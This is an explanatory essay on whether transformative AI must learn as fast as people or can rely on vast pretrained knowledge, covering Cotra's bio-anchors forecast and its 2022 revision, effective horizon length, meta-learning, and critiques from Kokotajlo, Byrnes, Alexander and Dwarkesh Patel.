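# Does transformative AI need to learn as fast as people do, or is vast memorised knowledge enough?

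## What it means to know a great deal and what it means to learn fast

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Humans pick up new skills from little experience. Today's AI models get most of their ability before anyone uses them, through slow training on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and they adapt only within limits afterwards. Forecasters disagree about whether a system that learned nearly everything in advance could still be transformative, or whether change on that scale requires AI that learns on the job about as fast as a person does.

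Suppose a firm hires an accountant who has a degree but doesn't know how the firm works. Within a few weeks she knows which clients pay late, which manager wants the total before the explanation, and what an odd code in the ledger means. She learned most of this from single incidents that nobody set up as lessons. A language model given the same job starts with the contents of most accountancy textbooks and a good deal of foreign tax law, but no information about the firm. A colleague can explain the ledger code, and the model can apply the explanation for as long as the text stays in its input. But in the usual arrangement, the model itself is the same after a hundred days in the job as it was on the first, however many notes have accumulated.

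### How large a change counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy set out a detailed definition of transformative AI in 2016. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that the term defines a system by its effects on the world, whereas "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) defines one by its capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI in an interview with Daniel Filan as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) expresses the same measure as growth in world output of roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year.

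An economy that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3 per cent that is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years, and at 30 per cent it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Because growth compounds, two economies starting at the same size and growing at these rates would differ in size by much more than a factor of ten after a generation.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years |
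|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 95 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 times |

The world economy is now growing by about 3 per cent a year. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Growth of 30 per cent would be unprecedented, but growth has accelerated tenfold before: in the data that Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Cotra's definition also assumes that firms use the software wherever doing so would be profitable, so a system can qualify even if adoption is slow.

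This is a very demanding standard, but it sets no requirement for learning. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be "somewhat less overall capable" than a human, with superhuman abilities in some areas and gaps in others. Definitions of AGI can be stricter about learning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) got nine points for general knowledge and none for storing new long-term memories, an extreme case of the accountant's advantage. A system that scores zero for memory storage cannot reach 100, so it cannot be AGI under this definition. Whether it could be transformative is a separate, empirical question, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

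### How a model learns, slowly and quickly

AI models of this kind are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes training as a process that adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights store what the model has learned.

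The standard way to adjust a network's weights is gradient descent. The simplest example is a network with one weight, w, which estimates the price of a house in thousands of dollars by multiplying its floor area, in hundreds of square metres, by w. If the weight starts at 200 and a house of 100 square metres sells for 300, the estimate is 100 too low. Gradient descent computes the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight, here 2 × (200 − 300) = −200, and moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 200 to 202, and a second pass over the same house takes it to 203.96. Each pass removes 2 per cent of the remaining error, so the network needs about 230 passes to come within 1 of the right price, while a person would know the price after hearing it once.

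A larger step would fix the error on this one house immediately. But a large network uses the same billions of weights for everything it has learned, so a big correction for one example tends to worsen the fit to others. Developers therefore take small steps over a great many examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the first and broadest stage of training runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

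Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and models appear to do badly on it. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, compare the trillions of words from which the best language models learn with the millions from which children learn to speak. The gap is real, but the ratio is hard to interpret because the model learns many languages, some law and a lot of computer code from its trillions of words, while the child also has eyes, hands and a brain that evolution shaped in advance. The accountant's few weeks are hard to compare too, since they build on twenty-odd years of earlier experience.

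Models also have a much faster way to adapt. If the input contains three of the firm's invoices with the correct codes and a fourth without a code, a good model will often supply the missing one. This is called in-context learning, because the model adapts to information in its current input without any change to its weights. The adaptation is lost once the invoices are removed from the input. The ability became obvious in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on that model, reports that GPT-3, unlike its smaller predecessor GPT-2, could take on new tasks from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word.

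Slow training can produce a fast learner because of meta-learning, which means training a system on many learning problems so that it becomes a better learner itself. Irie and Lake describe the procedure in terms of episodes. In one episode the network gets a few demonstrations (the word "skip" goes with one symbol, "jump" with another, and here is how "jump twice" comes out) and then a query, "skip twice". Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

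p_θ(target answer | demonstrations, query),

that is, the probability of the right answer given the demonstrations and the query together. If the next episode attaches different symbols to the words, a network that stored the old pairings gains nothing from them. It does better only by getting better at using demonstrations. After enough episodes developers can freeze the weights and the network will still handle new problems of that type. Irie and Lake build such episodes deliberately. Ordinary text seems to supply something similar by accident, because so many documents set up a pattern and then continue it.

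The accountant still has one advantage over a model that learns in context, which is that her skills accumulate. Continual learning means improving steadily from experience during use without losing earlier skills. Neural networks have long struggled with this, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a network is trained to tell animals apart in photographs, then trained on written characters without seeing the animals again, its performance on animals can collapse. Irie and Lake trace this to the training objective, which at each stage rewards success only on the current task, so the network isn't penalised for forgetting earlier ones.

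Researchers can save old examples and mix them into later training, although Irie and Lake regard this as sidestepping the problem. After release, developers keep large models current with further training and access to databases of recent facts, as the *International AI Safety Report* describes. An employer has no reason to care whether the meaning of the sixth column is stored in the weights or in a text file, provided the model finds it at the right moment and uses it properly. That is a demanding condition, since much of what the accountant picks up is judgement that she could not easily write down.

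### Grades of memorisation

"Memorisation" can mean anything from verbatim recall to a stock of reusable methods, and people who say that models merely memorise do not always mean the same thing.

The crudest case is a lookup table, a list of every possible input with an answer beside each, like the multiplication table on a classroom wall. A language model cannot be one of these. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 50,000 of them. The number of different inputs that are only 20 tokens long is

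50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93,

or about 10^94. Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10^80. One might object that nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, which is true. So allow only ten sensible choices at each position. That still gives 10^20 inputs, while a training set of ten trillion tokens has room for at most 10^13 stretches of 20 tokens, or one in ten million. A model that responds sensibly to ordinary new sentences is therefore doing something other than finding them on a list. The calculation excludes only the pure table, however. A model could store a huge amount of text word for word and handle the rest by fairly shallow means, and the arithmetic would be the same.

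Recall of facts is already more flexible than a table, because a model that has stored the capital of Mongolia can give it in answer to a question in almost any wording. But a model can store a fact without retrieving it reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine points out of ten for knowledge but only four out of ten for retrieval, a category that includes not making things up. Recall also can't supply a fact that was never in the data, such as the code in the ledger.

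A model interpolates when it handles a new case by placing it between cases it has seen. If it has seen prices for houses of 100 and 120 square metres, it can estimate one for 110. It can also draft a letter to a tenant whose situation falls between those in letters it has seen. Interpolation works inside the training distribution, the range of situations that the training data covers, and becomes unreliable outside it. The wider that range is, the less serious this limitation is. Irie and Lake point out that training on internet-scale text makes a model less likely to encounter anything unlike its training data. This seems to be a large part of why models can do so much with memorised knowledge.

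Stored procedures generalise further, because they apply to inputs that resemble nothing in the data. Long addition is the standard example. A network could conceivably store the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but not those of the roughly 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers. The rule for adding columns and carrying is the same length in both cases. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses this to explain large models. Early in training, the easiest way to reduce error is to store some of the sums, since tens of thousands of them may take no more room in the network than the general rule. As the data grow, the stored sums cover a smaller share of them, and eventually the easiest way to predict the data is to learn addition itself. The essay argues for this explanation rather than measuring it, but cites results that fit. Software agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video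 game learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but with thousands of levels they began to cope with ones they had never seen.

A method for learning is a procedure too, and meta-learning is a way of storing one. This blurs the distinction between vast memorised knowledge and fast learning. A model that has memorised a rich enough set of procedures has also memorised some ability to learn quickly, though it remains unclear how widely that ability applies and how long the model retains what it learns.

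### Three claims that people run together

People often conflate three claims, any one of which could be true while the other two are false: that models learn less efficiently than people, that AI must learn efficiently to be transformative, and that models only memorise.

A model that learns inefficiently may still do more than memorise. It might need a million times as many worked sums as a child before it can add, yet still learn the actual procedure. This inefficiency need not prevent it from transforming the economy, because developers pay for a training run once and can copy the result as often as they like. Cotra's working picture is of a single trained model used everywhere. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Someone who accepts that definition can consistently call an inefficient learner unintelligent and still expect it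 to transform the economy.

The claim that transformation needs efficient learning is mainly about the world and only indirectly about models. It depends on how much of the work that drives growth involves situations for which nobody could have prepared a system. Research is the obvious candidate, and Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* concentrates on AI that could automate essentially all the human activity behind scientific and technological advance. If that work does need fast learning, it would still need it after someone built a model that learned as fast as a person, but the requirement would no longer be an obstacle. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, thought that transformation might require abilities that short training tasks do not teach, and also that models trained on short tasks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 per cent of valuable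 human work. These views are compatible, because saving 5 per cent of the world's labour once would create an enormous industry but would not by itself make output grow by 30 per cent every year.

A system that only memorises could in principle learn fast and be transformative. Suppose it stored any fact after seeing it once but could do nothing except recall. It would be more sample-efficient on facts than any human, and it could be transformative if most valuable work consisted of finding answers that somebody had already written down. That is probably a poor description of the economy, and the lookup-table calculation shows that pure verbatim storage is a poor description of language models. Still, a finding that a model loses yesterday's correction is evidence about how it learns, and a forecast of its economic effects also requires an argument about which kinds of work drive growth.

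## The forecasting argument that rapid learning is required, and its reversal

In 2020 Cotra argued that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, but two years later she no longer thought so. The argument was part of a forecast, often called "bio anchors", of when developers would be able to afford to train a transformative model. Training a model to learn that quickly looked very expensive, so anyone who thought it necessary had a reason to expect transformative AI later.

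### Why a transformative model might have to learn quickly

Suppose that a single model, trained in 2020, had made the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubled by about 2024. Cotra saw broadly two ways for that to happen. The model could take over so many jobs that large parts of the economy moved almost immediately to the speed at which AI workers think. Alternatively, it could speed up research and development by much more than ten times, so that some other powerful technology arrived within a couple of years and raised growth in its turn. (Her examples include atomically precise manufacturing and the emulation of whole brains.)

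Both routes seem to involve situations that no training data could fully cover. A model that can stand in for almost any worker has to learn whatever the job turns out to involve, as the accountant learned the ledger code. An automated scientist has to learn ideas that did not exist when its developers collected the data. It would also have to learn them with very little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up.

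Gradient descent did not look capable of this. Cotra noted that professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, meaning the time a person would take to play the same games. OpenAI's program for another game, DOTA, used 7,000 subjective years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 3,000 years of reading, and she judged it still much less useful than a person in virtually every job that consists of working with language.

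She suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what an incident shows and change only the relevant beliefs. Gradient descent makes the same kind of adjustment for every example. Researchers had used it for decades without a dramatic improvement in sample efficiency, so she thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would hand-write a learning algorithm that came close to human efficiency, which left meta-learning as the remaining option.

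The argument's weakest step is probably the one from "AI must cope with novelty" to "AI must cope with novelty as efficiently as a human does". A model that needs ten times as much practice as a person, but practises ten times as fast, acquires a skill in the same number of days. This works for skills that a computer can practise by itself, such as programming, but not for those that require practice with customers or living cells, which do not speed up. So the argument looks stronger for replacing workers in general than for speeding up research, and weakest for research done entirely on computers.

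Cotra thought that slow learners could still automate or greatly speed up more than 5 per cent of valuable work. She based this estimate on jobs that divide into short, fairly repetitive pieces. To automate customer service, for example, developers could train a model on internet text and then on transcripts of past calls, put it on live calls, and improve it with customers' ratings. Routine coding, booking appointments and factory work that involves tying knots or folding seemed similar. The work of a scientist who learns a new field over several months seemed harder to automate this way, because it takes so long to find out whether the scientist has done well.

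### What a fast learner would cost to train

Cotra measured this delay by "effective horizon length", the average amount of experience a model must go through before its developers can tell whether a small change to the weights has made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her list of what makes the horizon long: rare or noisy feedback, actions whose consequences take time to play out, chance, and unusual inputs that matter a lot.

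Predicting the next word of a document has a horizon of about a second, because the prediction can be checked against the real next word. For a customer service call, the horizon is a few minutes at most. Learning to learn has a much longer horizon. If a change to the weights makes a model better at picking up unfamiliar games, nobody will notice until the model has played one for some time.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses "time horizon" to mean how long a person would need for the tasks that a finished model can complete at a given success rate. Cotra's horizon instead describes the feedback that a model gets during training. In principle, a model could train entirely on one-second feedback and still finish a job that takes a person all day.

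Cotra looked to evolution for a default horizon for learning in general, as opposed to learning games. Natural selection seems to have tuned animals to learn quickly, and it tested each variation over roughly one generation, which lasted several months or years for the relevant ancestors. Her naive starting point was that training a fast learner would require a similar horizon. A separate, more extreme hypothesis in the same report was that training would take as much computation as evolution had.

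Her formula for the cost of training is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, that the model performs in one subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of weights. A model with P weights needs K × P^α horizons' worth of experience. She estimated from earlier training runs that K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many weights needs about 6.3 times as much experience.

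She worked through the example of a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to get good at an unfamiliar game, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 billion weights and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Then

P^0.8 = (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 3.8 × 10^7,

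K × P^0.8 ≈ 1,700 × 3.8 × 10^7 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10,

10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

(Her printed formula uses 10^11 for P, which would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but her stated total of 2 × 10^25 matches the 3 billion weights.) At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training would cost roughly $200 million. The model would practise for 65 billion subjective hours, or more than 7 million years. She was not surprised that nobody had paid for this, since a quick learner of video games would be worth so little, so she did not treat meta-learning's poor record up to 2020 as strong evidence against it.

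A transformative model would be far bigger. Her central estimates were 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, about ten times her figure for the human brain, and 3 × 10^14 weights. Putting these estimates into the same formula shows how much the result depends on the horizon.

| Effective horizon | Training computation | Cost at 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP | $65 trillion |
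| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10^34 FLOP | $230,000 trillion |
| 1 year | 2.0 × 10^38 FLOP | $2 billion trillion |

Even the cheapest of these was out of reach in 2020, so the forecast was mostly about how fast cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would close the gap. The size of the gap depended on the horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible.

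She also gave reasons why the horizon might be shorter than the evolutionary default. Human supervisors can reward behaviour that tends to have good results later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain the steps together to reach a decision, and then train the model to reach that decision directly. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned in roughly this way. Some skills generalise from short cases to long ones, as long addition does.

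Her remaining reason was that the slow part of a task may be the simple part. She imagined a robot that has to learn to control a complicated body and also to keep walking left, with a reward only after 10,000 steps. Working the limbs takes a great many weights but gets feedback at every step, while "keep going left" takes hardly any weights and gets feedback after 10,000. If N weights handle movement and M handle direction, the effective horizon might be something like

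(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

With 999 weights for movement to every one for direction, that comes to 11 steps. OpenAI's DOTA program may be a real example. Its horizon was about two minutes, in games that Cotra estimated at about 20 minutes, yet it beat strong players, largely because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. But Cotra admitted that it is hard to say what share of a network any one skill occupies, or whether the question makes sense.

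### A lower bar

Cotra had previously pictured the first transformative model automating science in general, which would amount to a huge increase in the number of scientists and lead to runaway technological progress. In August 2022 she changed her mind and said that automating most of the tasks in AI research and engineering would be enough. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist. With models that made the field ten times faster, they would need about one year, so the world would change almost as soon as if they had built the AI scientist directly.

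This matters because AI research suits models that learn slowly unusually well. Developers can train a model on all the public code on the internet, their own companies' code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises written by slightly smaller models. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thought and failed experiment that went into it. Part of the work is trying small changes to a network's design or training method and keeping those that help, which a model can do in bulk. A model might therefore do most of the job while staying close to its training distribution.

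Feedback is harder to get in other fields. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss Narayanan's earlier proposal that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers must wait for a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent to fail in real conditions before they can correct it, and the public may not want to be the test subjects. Much of AI research avoids this limit because the experiments run on the researchers' own computers.

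Cotra no longer believed that the first transformative models would need to learn efficiently, but she had not become more optimistic about meta-learning. In two years she had seen little evidence that anyone could train a fast learner with less compute than she had estimated, or that gradient descent could match human efficiency without meta-learning. She still expected efficient learners eventually, through meta-learning or a much better learning algorithm, but probably only after inefficiently trained coding models had sped up AI research a great deal.

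She named two results that would count as evidence of efficient learning:

- Developers train a model on a number of video games, and it then learns to play a new one decently after a few hours of experience.
- Gradient descent alone produces good performance on language tasks from only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime.

She also explained why two well-known results did not qualify. A language model that sees a couple of English sentences with French translations will translate the next one, but a bilingual person would see the pattern immediately, so the task involves hardly any learning. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, had seemed to match human efficiency with a couple of hours of experience per game. In her view, it spent those hours learning things a person works out in 15 to 60 seconds, such as that the paddle moves sideways and that enemies are deadly. One reader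 thought this unfair because the person has already spent years watching objects move and collide. That seems right as an explanation of where human efficiency comes from, but an employer who hires the person also gets the benefit of those years.

Another reader accepted that models might automate the search for small improvements, but doubted that this would lead to automated science. This reader thought that tweaks to a network's design are easy to find, whereas a learning algorithm far more efficient than gradient descent is a different kind of discovery, with no obvious list of candidates to try.

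This objection shows that Cotra's revised view leaves open whether transformation requires fast learning. Under the 2020 definition, the economy has to grow ten times faster, and a model that only does AI research would bring that about through its successors. If those successors must learn quickly to run laboratories and replace workers, then fast learning is still necessary, but AI helps to invent it. If better versions of current models' abilities are enough, fast learning may never be necessary.

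In 2020 she gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she gave it 35 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2040. The odds for 2036 had roughly tripled, from 0.18 to 0.54. Dropping the need for fast learning was only one reason for the change. She listed her reasons in rough order of importance, with the lower bar first and the doubts about meta-learning second, but she also found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Models had also kept improving with scale, and had beaten some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected.

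### Whether faster researchers would mean faster research

The revised argument rests on the assumption that a shortage of skilled labour is what holds AI research back. A commenter on Cotra's update disputed this. He argued that computing power limits even many small experiments and is a major constraint on work at the frontier, where most record results appear. High scores on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that had impressed her, came mainly from combining simple and mostly familiar techniques with enormous computation. Removing the humans entirely would not make the computers any faster. He added that human labour does limit work on making hardware more efficient, but that a model would have less public data on this work to learn from.

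This objection could be serious. Suppose half the time behind a typical advance is spent waiting for experiments to run, and the other half on thinking and coding. Even infinitely fast AI researchers would then only double the pace. A tenfold speedup would be possible only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original time, unless researchers could manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

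According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, AI could design experiments better, catch subtle bugs and analyse results sooner. If such improvements cut the waiting in the example above to a fifth, and AI did everything else a hundred times faster, an advance would take 0.5/5 + 0.5/100 = 0.105 of the original time, a speed-up of about 9.5. But the researchers were unsure how far many small experiments can replace a few large ones, because some algorithms work only at large scale.

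*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives another answer to the objection. Developers make many improvements after the main training run by finding better ways to use the existing model. These improvements often depend more on clever ideas than on big experiments, so abundant AI labour could speed them up even if the supply of chips stayed the same. The presentation also attributes slightly more of the total progress to software improvements of all kinds than to increases in computation.

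Each improvement makes AI researchers better at finding more, but improvements also become harder to find. Whether the process would keep going depends on which effect is stronger. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the effective AI workforce, and slows down again if it yields less. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

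The objection about computation seems strong against a speed-up of ten times or more, but much weaker against one of two or three times. It also makes sample efficiency matter again, because if experiments are scarce, the most valuable researcher is the one who learns the most from each. A slow learner with a vast memory of past experiments may do this well as long as new results resemble old ones.

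### A special ingredient, or an algorithm that people write

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought that Cotra's original forecast gave too much weight to the need for a special ingredient. She had averaged several guesses about how much computation training would take. One of the lowest, the lifetime anchor, assumed about as much as a human brain performs before adulthood, and she gave it 5 per cent of the weight. Neural networks with short horizons got 20 per cent. Kokotajlo read the remaining 75 per cent as a bet that training would need an extra ingredient that required much more computation. That is slightly too harsh because, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her report, ten of those points covered the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

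Kokotajlo compared the matter to flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but someone in 1900 could have concluded that aeroplanes were a long way off because nobody knew how to control one or understood what makes flight efficient. Kokotajlo accepted that Cotra's point about efficiency was a genuine argument, unlike the bad argument that whatever took evolution a long time must be hard to build. But he suspected that her references to hundreds of millions of generations made the good argument sound better than it was.

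The objection about evolution mostly fails, because Cotra took the length of a generation from evolution, not the number of generations. She based her case for meta-learning on the track record of gradient descent. The comparison with flight is more useful, though it supports a weaker conclusion than Kokotajlo's. Aeroplanes did need control, but the Wright brothers achieved it within a few years, so a missing ingredient can be necessary and still be easy to find.

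He also argued that human learning itself has a very short horizon, perhaps a second, since the brain is constantly updating. Another participant replied that the horizon is a property of the task, not the learning algorithm. But they agreed that developers could do nearly all the training on short tasks and then a little on long ones, which would keep the average horizon short.

Two participants in that exchange put all the weight on short horizons in their own versions of Cotra's model. One got a median date of 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and the other got 2031. Both had also changed other assumptions, which evidently mattered about as much as the horizon did.

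Cotra had thought it unlikely that people would write an efficient learning algorithm by hand. Steven Byrnes expects that they will in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, written when GPT-3 was the leading language model. He thinks engineers will work out, at least in outline, how the learning algorithm of the human neocortex operates, and then program something similar. He objects to the view that gradient descent will play the part of evolution and discover an intelligent learner whose workings nobody understands.

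Byrnes mainly argues that automated search suits algorithms that are too complicated for people to write and that take little compute to run, since a search has to run its candidates a huge number of times. A program that labels photographs is a good candidate because it runs quickly and has to capture a great deal of detail about what trucks and dogs look like. Learning algorithms are poor candidates because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few general principles, such as that things seen once will probably turn up again. He adds that people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, and he expects a learner found by blind search to run many orders of magnitude slower than one its programmers understood.

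The algorithm he has in mind would learn all the time. If it thinks about a hard question for ten seconds, what it learns in the first five should change how it thinks in the next five. People do this, and without it a person would be "like an amnesiac". GPT-3 did not learn this way, since its weights stayed fixed while it answered.

Byrnes therefore agrees with Cotra's 2020 view that powerful AI will learn efficiently, but disagrees about how much training it takes to get there. If people write the learning algorithm themselves, the AI doesn't need millions of subjective years of practice at learning, and the table above is of little use for predicting the date. The date then depends on when somebody has the right idea, which is harder to forecast than the price of chips.

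In-context learning is the obvious counterexample, since gradient descent found the procedure without anyone writing it. Byrnes mentions something close to this and grants that the trained GPT-3 is in a sense a learning algorithm, but he doubts that it is the right kind to be sufficient for AGI. Later models have weakened his contrast further, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their early results become input for later steps.

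Byrnes's argument is also about AGI, which he expects to build up an understanding of subjects nobody has thought about before. He could be right about AGI even if models that cannot do this automate most AI research. The two views would then fit together quite well, because the algorithm Byrnes expects people to write is one of the things that Cotra, after 2022, expected AI to help them find.

### What the forecast got wrong

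Scott Alexander reviewed the original forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He credits Cotra with predicting that AI would keep improving as computation grew, and with coming close on spending and chip prices, but he considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30 per cent a year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent.

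Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of programs that classify images. In seven years, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold, an efficiency gain of about 70 per cent a year. She adjusted the rate downwards because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a transformative task that nobody has yet managed. Alexander reports that later research pointed the other way, showing that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

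Algorithmic progress in this sense can occur without any gain in sample efficiency, because a method can process the same data with less computation while learning no more from each example. So the error does not show that models came to learn like people sooner than she expected.

Astral Codex Ten reports that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) was forecast to grow 3.6 times a year but actually grew 10.7 times a year. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take nearly 22 years to cover at the forecast rate and less than 12 at the actual rate. This fits a recalculation he cites by John Crox. Crox put the newer growth figures into a version of Davidson's 2023 model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got an estimated date of 2030 for AGI.

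Alexander also thinks that the choice between horizons hardly mattered, because the high and low guesses cancelled out and any difference between them is small next to twelve orders of magnitude. This is true of the average, but it understates how much the date forecast in 2020 depended on whether a transformative model had to be a fast learner. Going from a horizon of one second to one of a year multiplies the compute needed for training by about 30 million. This adds 13 or 14 years to the wait at the growth rate that Cotra assumed, and about seven at the actual rate.

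He rules out a horizon of seconds because METR has found models completing tasks that take people hours. He seems to confuse the two kinds of horizon. Cotra's one-second hypothesis was about the feedback a model gets in training, and it allowed for models that could do much longer tasks once trained. In 2025 the AI Futures Project guessed that about 90 per cent of training was still next-token prediction, with most of the rest on simple coding problems and short essays.

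Task lengths have since grown faster than Cotra predicted. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, her 2026 review of her own forecasts, reports an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed half the time on software tasks about 12 hours long. She does not take the exact number literally, because there are few very long tasks to test on. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) thought that models with relatively short time horizons, perhaps even the current ones, could have a large impact, given a broader training distribution and a lot of tedious work to adapt them to each use.

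If those 12 hours are mostly due to next-token prediction, short-horizon training has gone much further than the evolutionary default suggested. But developers have also begun to reward models for finishing whole tasks, which lengthens the horizon in Cotra's sense. The AI Futures Project thinks this change in training may be one reason task lengths started to grow faster in 2024.

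## The cost of teaching skills in advance compared with learning on the job

Someone has to build whole tasks before developers can reward a model for finishing them. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks the world's work involves far too many skills for anyone to build training tasks for all of them. In two essays from June and December 2025, he argued that AI will not take over most office work until it can learn on the job. Most of his critics agree that models learn less well than people, but disagree with him about how much this matters or how long it will last.

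### An assistant that does not improve

Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help make his podcast. He asked them to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post online and write essays with him, passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, and they stayed at that level, even though these are short, text-based tasks that ought to suit a language model. A new human assistant might do worse in her first week, but she would notice what Patel changed and what the audience liked, and after a few months she would be good at the job.

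Users can correct a model by writing better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what happened, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play. Nobody learns the saxophone from the notes, however good they become.

Patel grants that models learn something within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, it made good suggestions for the next one, but it lost this sense of his taste when the session ended. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, summarises a long session and carries on from the summary. Patel found that it would then undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to do worse outside software, where less of what workers know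 is written down.

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had told him that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even without further progress, because data on those tasks are so valuable and easy to collect. Patel agreed that models could do many of the tasks tolerably well, but he doubted that they could do whole jobs, since they would never build up an understanding of the firm.

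He estimated a 50% chance that an AI would be able to do his small business's taxes by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Patel does not accept that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology. He borrows Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants find work in an unfamiliar economy almost immediately, and that AI with the same abilities would too. This seems a fair reply to blaming inertia alone, but it does not show that learning is the missing ability, because a firm might also reject a model for making too many mistakes.

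### A lesson for every skill

Developers usually teach a model a practical skill through reinforcement learning. They set up an environment, such as an imitation of Excel, and give the model a task, such as making a table of revenue by region. The model makes many attempts, an automatic grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that the successful approaches become more likely.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies that sell environments, and put the price of an imitation website at about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these sites. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product like Slack, the office messaging service. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a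 year.

Patel (2025) thinks that teaching skills in advance cannot cover ordinary work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of white blood cell, or only looked like one. She thought AI would struggle with this. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for this task would be easy.

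The researcher was probably right about the macrophages, but the model would have to suit the way this laboratory prepares its slides. The next small task would need another round of training, and so would the same task in a different laboratory. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to retrain them in this way, although their tasks differ between firms and even from day to day.

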